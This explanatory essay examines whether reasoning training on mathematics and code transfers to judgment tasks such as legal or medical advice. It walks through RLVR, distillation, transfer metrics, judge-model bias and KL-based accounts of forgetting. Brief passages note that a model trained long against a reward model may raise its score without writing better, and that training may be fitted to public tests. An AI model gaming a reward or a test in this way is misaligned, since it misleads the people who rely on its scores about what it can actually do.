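# Does training AI to reason in mathematics and code improve its judgment elsewhere? The evidence

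## What reasoning training is and what it might transfer to

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Since 2024 the companies that build these models have added a stage called reasoning training, which makes a model write out its working at length before it answers. Most of the practice problems come from mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, and the models have become far better at both. It is less clear whether the same training helps with work that no computer can check, such as advising a patient, drafting a legal argument or guessing how a friend will take bad news, and people who build the models disagree about it.

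### Imitating solutions and practising on problems

Reasoning training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to answer questions or hold a conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a base model that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages and e-books. Much of that text was mathematics and code, so the model had learned from many examples of worked reasoning before its reasoning training began.

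One way to continue from there is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Trainers collect problems with written solutions and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those solutions word for word. The solutions often come from a stronger model, and the process is then called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers point out that solutions written by people tend to leave out doubt and checking, so a model that copies them gets little practice at either.

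The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training models after the base stage. One of the people behind that recipe, Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the method down to a short cycle:

1. Give the model a question and have it write several separate attempts.
2. Run a verifier, a program or model that compares each final answer with a known correct one. For code, the verifier runs the attempt against a set of tests.
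3. Adjust the model so that the correct attempts become more likely.
4. Repeat, coming back to the same questions many times.

Take a question that Lambert uses, the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The answer is 77. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek's method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

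$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage", which sets how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. If one attempt in four succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the eight primes correctly | 77 | 1 | +1.73 |
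| Counts 1 as a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Forgets 19 | 58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Counts 9 as a prime | 86 | 0 | −0.58 |

If three of the four had been right, each correct attempt would have received only +0.58 and the one failure −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. RLVR can only reinforce successes that the model already produces occasionally.

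The verifier in this example checks only the final answer. An attempt that reached 77 through two errors that cancel out would earn the same reward of 1 as one with no errors. Training also makes every part of a rewarded attempt more likely, including any line in which the model rechecks a sum. If attempts with such lines are right more often, the lines become more common, even though nobody has rewarded checking itself. DeepSeek saw this happen in R1-Zero, a version of its model trained with RLVR directly from the base model. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it went back over its work.

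In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model seen as a rule for choosing what to write next. RLVR is on-policy because the model learns from text it has just produced, while SFT on someone else's solutions is off-policy. Off-policy training can push a model toward text it would almost never have written, with unknown effects on its other behavior. On-policy training shifts the odds among things the model was already fairly likely to write. This difference is a reason to expect the two kinds of training to have different side effects, even when they use the same problems.

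### Why mathematics and code came first

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says a model can practise a task only if it can start afresh, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Mathematics with a known answer and code with tests meet all three conditions, but plenty of useful work doesn't. Epoch AI's early-2025 newsletter essay *The promise of reasoning models* gives the example of a robot arm loading a dishwasher, where a single attempt can take minutes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

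For tasks without a checkable answer, trainers can use a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score whole responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, and companies use it to teach models to be pleasant and useful in conversation. A reward model can, for example, score an explanation of opportunity cost for clarity and helpfulness. But the score is a prediction of what people would like, and a model trained for a long time may find ways to raise it without writing anything better. DeepSeek kept reward models out of its mathematics and code training for this reason, and named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

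Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that AI improved so fast at coding partly because tests give a clear yes or no, and partly because businesses pay for it, so most of the people at a lab work on it.

Two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made the method standard. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on September 12. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with a published method and weights that anyone could download. R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method, and by the end of 2025 Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Progress in mathematics has continued. Quanta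 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem on its first try in May 2026.

### What counts as judgment

A judgment task is one where a good answer depends on weighing considerations, and where no automatic check can verify the answer when it is given. Examples include deciding whether to settle a lawsuit and how much to tell a frightened patient.

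Studies that claim to measure judgment in fact use three rather different things:

- Exam questions in law or medicine. These have an answer key, so a verifier could grade them. Strictly speaking they fall outside the definition, however much the subject matter calls for judgment in practice.
- Forecasts. Nothing can grade a forecast on the day, but events settle it later. Even then one outcome says little, since an event given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. It takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.
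- Open-ended work, such as a legal memo, a short story or a reply to someone in distress. Only people can grade it. They may do so against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that experts have usually written, and many evaluations save money by having another language model, a judge model, stand in for the people.

OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from algebra to professional law. OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that were mainly about language. These finished products differed in more than their reasoning training, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect. But they show that a model can improve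 on exams in nearly every subject without people preferring its answers on some language tasks.

Transfer varies in distance as well as kind. Psychologists who study human learning distinguish near transfer, where practice helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, where it helps with tasks that differ in both content and form. If training on competition mathematics improves a model's physics calculations, that is near transfer. An improvement in its condolence letters would be very far transfer.

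### Better, no worse, or worse

After reasoning training, a model may do better, about the same, or worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. Improvement and preservation are easy to confuse, because a company can describe either one by saying that its new model "generalizes". Lambert, for instance, considers it the most important feature of the *Tulu 3* recipe that the model kept its overall performance on a broad set of tests while it learned to get more answers right. Preserving performance is an achievement, since earlier attempts to improve mathematics often made models worse elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that training on mathematics improved the model in other subjects. If reasoning training only preserves other abilities, judgment tasks will need their own training signal.

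When a model improves after reasoning training, the training may have given it a new ability or brought out one that the base model already had but seldom used. Researchers call the second case elicitation. They usually distinguish the two by letting the base model and the trained model try each problem many times, then counting the problems each solves at least once. If the base model eventually solves every problem the trained model can, the training has only made correct answers more frequent.

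*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the elicitation view. It found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that RLVR models used, and that the range of problems the models could solve often shrank as training went on. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce patterns of reasoning that the smaller model did not have. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model on mathematics with RLVR and tested it on 90 AIME problems. The trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, which points the other way. But a base model might still catch up given several hundred attempts, so the two results don't strictly conflict. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from the 2025 paper,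 arguing that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of problems can take a model past the limits of its base.

Reasoning training may be more likely to improve judgment if it elicits abilities the base model already has than if it builds new ones. A base model has been trained on a great deal of law, medicine and fiction. If practice at mathematics mostly teaches it to make fuller use of that material, by working for longer and going back over mistakes, the benefit could plausibly extend to reading a contract or making a diagnosis, whereas a new skill at number theory probably wouldn't.

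### General habits, or only what earns a reward

That hope depends on the habits being general. OpenAI described o1 as learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck, and none of these sounds specific to mathematics. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such habits matter by giving two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. Both models started at a similar low level, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

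The researchers traced the difference to the models' working before the training began. Qwen's already contained checks and changes of course, which Llama's mostly lacked. They then fine-tuned Llama on examples of verification, backtracking, splitting a problem into subgoals, and working backward from the target. After that, reinforcement learning brought Llama level with Qwen. The fine-tuning worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Filler text of the same length had no effect, so extra length can't explain the improvement.

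This is good evidence that habits of reasoning can be separated from the content they come with, but much weaker evidence that they transfer to other tasks, because both the training and these tests used Countdown. Some of the details even count against transfer, since training reinforced whatever worked in the puzzle. When Llama started with all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backward faded. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until something fit.

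Lambert made an early case for the optimistic view in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* (January 2025). He argued that language models handle complexity best in small written steps, so training that improves those steps should help in many fields, including ones where nobody can verify the answer. He also described the skill as spending more effort on harder problems, which is useful almost anywhere. His early examples don't clearly support the argument, because training outside mathematics and code could explain them. OpenAI got reasoning models to apply safety policies, but another language model had checked their outputs against the policies during training, so safety was rewarded directly. R1 topped a leaderboard for creative writing and humor, but DeepSeek had trained it on writing and human preferences as well as mathematics.

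Anthropic's chief executive is also optimistic. In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said there was already "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. He had a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Early language models generalized poorly until their developers trained them on text from across the internet, and he expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as it moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Because his argument relies on training on many kinds of tasks, one could accept it and still think that training on mathematics and code alone would not generalize very far.

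Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, argued for pessimism about transfer in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Today's models, he said, are like the first student but even more heavily drilled, so it should be no surprise if their skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. He also suspected that companies design training tasks with the public tests in mind, which would raise scores without making the models more capable in ordinary use.

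Epoch AI's essay took a broadly similar view but differed on which skills would improve. It predicted that models would become superhuman at abstract problems whose answers are easy to verify, and would progress slowly on most paid work. Video editing, for example, would improve slowly because the feel for a good cut isn't written down anywhere and feedback on each edit is slow and expensive. But the essay said legal writing, theoretical science and financial modeling might improve a lot, because good work in those fields is easy to recognize even when nobody can prove it correct. If another model can also recognize good work, trainers can use its judgments as a reward, and legal writing would improve because it had its own training signal.

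## How transfer is measured

Predictions like Amodei's and Sutskever's are hard to settle, partly because researchers measure transfer in different ways. Two teams can use the same training and still disagree about whether it helped elsewhere because they started with different kinds of models, chose different tests, or graded the answers or summarized the scores differently. In one study, leaving out a single test cuts the transfer score from 29 to 5.

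In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2026), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of one base model on mathematics alone and then tested them on other subjects. Their 2025 preprint lists the score on every test, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### The starting model and the tests

A base model hasn't learned to answer questions, so it can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model in this study, scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test about planning. Guessing among four options would score 25%. The model was probably not giving its answers in a form the grading program could read. Almost any training that gets a model to finish with a clear answer will raise a score like that, and the rise will look like transfer even if the model is no better at planning.

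One check is to compare the gain with what ordinary conversational training does for the same base model. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage over several turns, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.0, and it scored 28.2 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The developer's conversational version, Qwen3-14B, scored 44.1 when it answered directly. The mathematics training therefore took the model about halfway to the level that general-purpose training reaches. Some of that gain may come from a better grasp of the passage, and some may come from learning to answer the question at all. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by starting from a model that already holds conversations, though such a model has less room to improve and more room to get worse.

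Measured transfer also depends on when in training the model is tested. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that scores in other subjects can fall early in supervised fine-tuning, then recover and improve as training continues. An early test may therefore show a loss even when further training would produce a gain.

Then there is the choice of tests. Huan and colleagues sorted theirs into three groups of four. The first is mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covers code, graduate-level science, planning and exams for healthcare specialists. The third group, which they call "non-reasoning", consists of:

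- CoQA.
- MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts.
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets.
- HaluEval, which asks models to tell factual content from invented content.

All twelve tests have an answer key or an automatic check, and none is a judgment task. A model could improve on every one without getting better at advising a client whether to settle. Even among checkable tasks, results depend on how far the task is from the training material. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Barriers* that gains from reinforcement learning can vanish in subjects that require a different pattern of reasoning.

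Automatic grading can go badly wrong, particularly with reasoning models, and make it look as if reasoning destroys comprehension. Qwen3-14B can either answer directly or write out its working first. With the working switched on, its CoQA score dropped from 44.1 to 2.6, and its HaluEval score from 70.7 to 5.5. The model is the same in both modes, so it can't have lost the ability to read a passage. Random guessing should get about half of a true-or-invented test right, so poor judgment about facts can hardly explain a score of 5.5. More likely, the grading program couldn't find the answer in the long working, or the model ran out of space before reaching one.

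### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer in a single number, the Transferability Index. For each test they take the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They average these gains within each group and divide one average by the other:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{mean relative gain on mathematics}}$$

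An index of 100 means that scores on the other tests improved by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. Zero means that the other scores did not change on average, and a negative index means that the model got worse elsewhere while it improved at mathematics. Here is the calculation for the non-reasoning tests, using the model that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
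|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 42.7 | 3.285 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 28.7 | 3.086 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 27.4 | 0.454 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 5.9 | 0.211 |
| **Mathematics, mean** | | | **26.2** | **1.759** |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 18.2 | 1.820 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 0.093 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 0.012 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 5.0 | 0.140 |
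| **Non-reasoning, mean** | | | **7.6** | **0.516** |

Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 gives an index of 29.3, but no single test showed a carry-over of about 30%. CoQA accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total relative gain on the non-reasoning tests, mainly because its starting score was so low. If it had started at 50 and risen by the same 18.2 points, its relative gain would have been 0.364 instead of 1.820. Without CoQA, the mean relative gain falls to 0.082 and the index to about 4.6. The IFEval gain is too small to be strong evidence either way, because chance alone can easily move a score by two points on a test with roughly 500 prompts.

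Low starting scores also distort the mathematics side. The two AIME exams account for about nine-tenths of the mathematics total. Dropping them but keeping CoQA would raise the index to 155, while dropping CoQA as well would give an index of about 25.

The same flaw affects the comparison between models. Among the released models in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a very small model trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest non-reasoning index, 104.5. Its average over the four non-reasoning tests fell slightly, from 17.7 to 17.6 or 17.7 depending on the rounding, although the index taken literally means that its mathematics training transferred perfectly. Its MC-TACO and IFEval scores fell slightly, while HaluEval rose from 1.1 to 2.1 and CoQA from 0.3 to 1.3. The index counted that one-point rise on CoQA as a relative gain of 333%. The base model had also scored zero on both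 AIME exams, where a relative gain is undefined, and the published index can be reproduced only by leaving those exams out.

### A small gain in mathematics

A ratio can also mislead when its denominator is small. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of the base model on solutions from a larger Qwen model, one on long solutions and the other on short ones.

| Model | Mean relative gain, mathematics | Mean relative gain, non-reasoning | Index | Average non-reasoning score |
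|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 0.52 | 29.3 | 53.2 |
| SFT, long solutions | 1.57 | −0.65 | −41.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, short solutions | 0.18 | −0.45 | −250 | 29.0 |

The short-solution model kept more of its other abilities, averaging 29.0 against 21.1, yet its index is about six times worse. This is because the index divides a model's losses by its gain in mathematics, and this model had hardly improved at mathematics. The −250 can reasonably be read as how much the model lost elsewhere for each unit of mathematics it gained, and by that measure training on short solutions did very badly. But anyone using the index to judge which model is now worse outside mathematics would pick the wrong one.

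Absolute gains avoid both problems. In percentage points, the non-reasoning average rose by 7.6 with reinforcement learning, fell by 16.6 with short solutions and fell by 24.5 with long ones, which is the order most people would expect from the scores. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from weaker models, reports the improvement on the original kind of data and the absolute gain on a new kind as separate figures. It also reports a net transfer score, which penalizes a model that gains on the new data by getting worse on the original. Separate figures make it easier to see how performance changed on the new data, even when the gain on the original data is large or small.

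### Why a score has no natural unit

Percentage points have their own weakness, because a one-point gain can represent more improvement at some scores than at others. Going from 10% to 20% on an exam may take much less improvement than going from 85% to 95%, or much more, depending on how the exam's questions vary in difficulty. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret, since even equal increases may not represent equal gains in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

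In the reinforcement-learning results, the benchmark with the larger improvement depends on whether we count correct answers or errors. The number of correct answers more than quadrupled on AIME 2024 and rose by only 45% on MATH500. But training removed 69% of the model's errors on MATH500, compared with 49% on AIME. Both comparisons are accurate, and the scores alone can't determine which is the right measure of mathematical ability.

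The choice affects the transfer ratio too. Here is the same calculation with improvement measured in three ways:

| Measure of improvement | All four non-reasoning tests | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain (the index) | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Gain in percentage points | 28.9 | 15.4 |
| Share of errors removed | 31.7 | 25.2 |

With all four tests, the three measures happen to agree. Without CoQA they range from 5 to 25, so neither 4.6 nor 29.3 is the "true" amount of transfer. In every version, this model improved somewhat outside mathematics, but by less than it improved at mathematics. Lewis makes the more general point that scores can often put models in the right order but are a poor guide to the size of the gap between them.

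Combining many benchmarks into one number leaves this problem unsolved and adds another for measuring transfer, because a model that improves only at mathematics can still score higher. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on about 50 benchmarks. Many of those that appeared from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which Lewis thinks may explain part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress that year. The *ADELE technical blog* objects to deriving general abilities from collections made up mostly of reasoning and mathematics tests, and proposes defining a set of abilities in advance and measuring each one. A simpler suggestion, from *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, is to put sample outputs side by side. For a condolence letter or a legal memo, that may be more informative than a number.

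### Grading work that has no answer key

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, researchers can grade it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For most other judgment tasks, the score depends on a grader's opinion.

Experienced lawyers are usually the best graders of legal memos, but they are expensive and disagree with each other, which limits how small a difference between two models a study can detect. A rubric reduces the disagreement by replacing one large question with many small ones. For a memo about a broken lease, it might award one point for finding the notice period and another for warning the tenant not to stop paying rent. But a long answer has more chances to earn points. Unless the rubric also deducts points, a memo that buries good advice under ten irrelevant warnings can outscore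 a short one that a client would use.

Judge models cost far less than experts, but they have known biases. They tend to favor longer answers, answers with headings and bulleted lists, and answers that resemble their own writing. Some also favor whichever answer comes first, which evaluators can offset by running each comparison in both orders.

These biases are a problem for research on reasoning training, which often changes how a model writes. If training makes answers longer and more orderly, a judge model may score them higher even when the advice is no better. Distillation makes the third bias worse, because a model trained on another model's solutions will probably write like that model. If the judge is that same model or a closely related one, it may score the answers higher for the similarity.

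People have some of the same tastes. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran it, introduced a correction called style control. The site's ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for differences in style:

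$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)]}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $x$ measures a feature of its answer such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. The computer estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and usually writes longer answers. The ordinary ranking would put A ahead by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If that length difference is enough to produce a 60% win rate across the whole site, the style term accounts for the entire 0.41, and the two models get equal strengths.

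The first version controlled for length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, which matters for reasoning models because they are often slow to respond. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the Arena's method to emotional tone because newer models had begun to write more expressively. As this extension suggests, the method can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure.

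The same regression would work on a judge model's verdicts, but the model's bias toward its own style is harder to remove because counting words or headings doesn't capture it. Using judges from several developers helps, as does checking a sample of their verdicts against those of experts.

Style control can also overcorrect. An answer is sometimes longer because it addresses a problem that a shorter one missed, and the regression can't fully separate that from padding. If reasoning training teaches a model to notice a second, conflicting clause in a tenant's lease, discussing that clause makes the answer longer, and controlling for length may remove some of the credit for finding it.

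## Training experiments comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

The effect of mathematics training on a model's other abilities seems to depend on the training method. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, sums up one side of the debate. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on synthetic tasks. According to *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), they found that RL could handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, while SFT was prone to memorizing. Later experiments tested how training on mathematics affects a model's coding, conversation and ability to follow instructions.

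### A survey of released models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* All nine models trained on written solutions got worse on the non-reasoning tests, as measured by the Transferability Index, while five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning improved.

The comparison is uneven, partly because the RL and SFT models had different starting points. All six RL models started as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained for conversation, so their scores had further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, started from the conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell from 80.0 to 47.7. SimpleRL-7B started from the base version and rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The two finished models follow instructions about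 equally well, but the comparison counts OpenThinker2's result as a severe loss and SimpleRL's as a slight gain. OpenThinker2 had also learned far more mathematics, solving 56% of the AIME 2024 problems compared with 16% for SimpleRL.

### The same questions, taught in different ways

In their controlled study, Huan and colleagues removed the difference in starting point by training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics questions. The RL copy made 16 attempts at each question. The two SFT copies learned from solutions written by Qwen3-32B, one from long solutions and the other from short ones. The researchers kept only the solutions that reached the right answer.

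| Test | Base model | RL | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

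The gains of more than 50 points on planning probably come mostly from answering in a readable form. In science, RL and SFT on long solutions produced scores within two points of each other. The methods differed much more on code and instruction following, where scores rose or held steady after RL but fell for both SFT copies.

Some of the SFT losses may come from the same grading problem that lowers the finished Qwen3-14B's scores when it writes out its working first. On IFEval, that model scored 90.5 without its working and 42.9 with it, about the same as the long-solution copy. The SFT copy may have learned to write out its working where the test called for just an answer.

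For example, the study's researchers asked the models for a resignation email and told them to begin by repeating the request word for word. The RL model did so and then wrote the email. The SFT model broke the rule by beginning with "Okay, so I need to write an email", then went over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens without producing the email. This failure doesn't mean that the model had lost the ability to write one. Thinking aloud also can't easily explain all the losses, because the short-solution copy did just as badly on IFEval.

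### Measuring how far a model has moved

Huan and colleagues suspected that SFT had disturbed more of the original model than reinforcement learning had, and they measured the disturbance in two ways. To measure internal drift, they gave the same questions to the base model and a trained copy, recorded the activity in each layer of the network, reduced it to two dimensions, and calculated the distance between the two models' average positions.

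On mathematics questions, the RL copy had moved 8.5 units, compared with 19.2 for the long-solution copy and 21.4 for the short-solution copy. On the non-reasoning tests, the RL copy and the long-solution copy had moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2 units), but the RL copy's average score was more than twice as high. The developer's finished Qwen3-14B had moved much further than either, 129.8 units, and scored best of all, so internal drift is a poor guide to damage.

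The other measurement compared the models' output probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible output $x$ a probability $P(x)$ and the trained model gives it $Q(x)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models match exactly and grows as they differ more. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of equation by factoring 80% of the time and with the quadratic formula 20% of the time, and both methods always work. Training shifts one copy to factoring 90% of the time and another to factoring 20% of the time, with the formula used for the rest.

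$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83$$

Both copies are as accurate as before, but the second has moved about 19 times as far. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually gives a different number, so the order of the models matters.

On the MATH500 questions, the RL copy's divergence from the base model was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for the SFT copy trained on short solutions. On IFEval the gap was proportionally larger, at 0.019 and 0.283. Huan and colleagues also checked how the base model ranked each token that the trained copies chose. On average, the RL copy's choices shifted by about one place in the ranking, and the short-solution copy's by more than ten.

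### Why on-policy training might forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings each for RL and SFT. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on older abilities hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

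To test the explanation more thoroughly, the researchers used a tiny image classifier that they could retrain many times. It had already learned to identify items of clothing, and they trained it to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the classifier could be perfectly accurate in many different ways. Whichever training method they used, the classifier's KL divergence from its original version, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models the figure was 71%. Lambert quotes only the higher figure in his textbook, which makes the relationship sound stronger than it is for the models people use.

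RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model factors an equation correctly 60% of the time, uses the formula correctly 20% of the time and gets the answer wrong the other 20%. A reward for correct answers scores both methods equally, so training removes the errors and leaves the methods in their original proportions, 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are always right, this one is closest to the starting point. The divergence, calculated with the trained model first as in their proof, is 0.22. SFT on a textbook that always uses the formula would push the model toward using it 100% of the time. At that point the divergence would be 1.61, and the model would be no more accurate than the one trained with RL.

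Shenfeld and colleagues found that other methods that stay close to the original model also protect old abilities, as expected if closeness is what protects them. Training a model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing the wrong ones, worked much like full RL. In the image experiment, they also calculated which correct labels were closest to the classifier's original answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

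Chen and colleagues saw similar differences in larger models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tests by 38.5 points on average. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting when the researchers collected those answers only once, before training. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the questions prevented most of it. The researchers agree that on-policy data is what matters, but they report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

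Huan and colleagues revised their conclusion in the same direction. Their 2025 preprint attributed better transfer to RL. The version published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, adds experiments and identifies on-policy training as the key mechanism, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning. If this is right, a developer could get the same benefit from SFT by having the model write its own training solutions.

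### Off-policy training that transfers well

The on-policy explanation does not easily explain some results in which models learned from other models' solutions and improved on a wide range of tasks. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of teaching models mathematics. The table gives one case of each and counts results on tests of logic, science, common sense and code.

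| Training | Model | Compared with the same model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Further text prediction on mathematical writing | DeepSeekMath | Better on 6 of 8 tests |
| SFT on science and engineering questions | MAmmoTH2-7B | Better on 4 of 8, worse on 3 |
| SFT on short mathematics solutions | Mistral-7B, trained on MetaMath | Worse on 6 of 8 |
| SFT on long mathematics solutions | LIMO | Better on 6 of 6 |
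| RL on mathematics questions | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | Better on 3 of 4, level on 1 |

The five models had different starting points and took different tests, so the table can't rank the methods. (The paper's text counts seven declines for the short-solution model, but its published scores show six.)

A cleaner comparison uses s1.1, a model trained on 1,000 questions with long solutions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite those solutions to about 420 tokens each and trained a second copy of the base model on the short versions. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the base model scored 65.4, the model trained on long solutions scored 73.9, and the one trained on short solutions scored 59.6. Both sets of solutions were off-policy, so the difference must come from their content. The long solutions included checking and changes of approach, and the model may have carried these over to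 logic.

Even so, a model can improve on exams and get worse at other tasks. In Huan and colleagues' survey, s1.1 fell from 79.1 to 52.8 on IFEval. LIMO, which was trained on 817 mathematics examples, fell by only three points.

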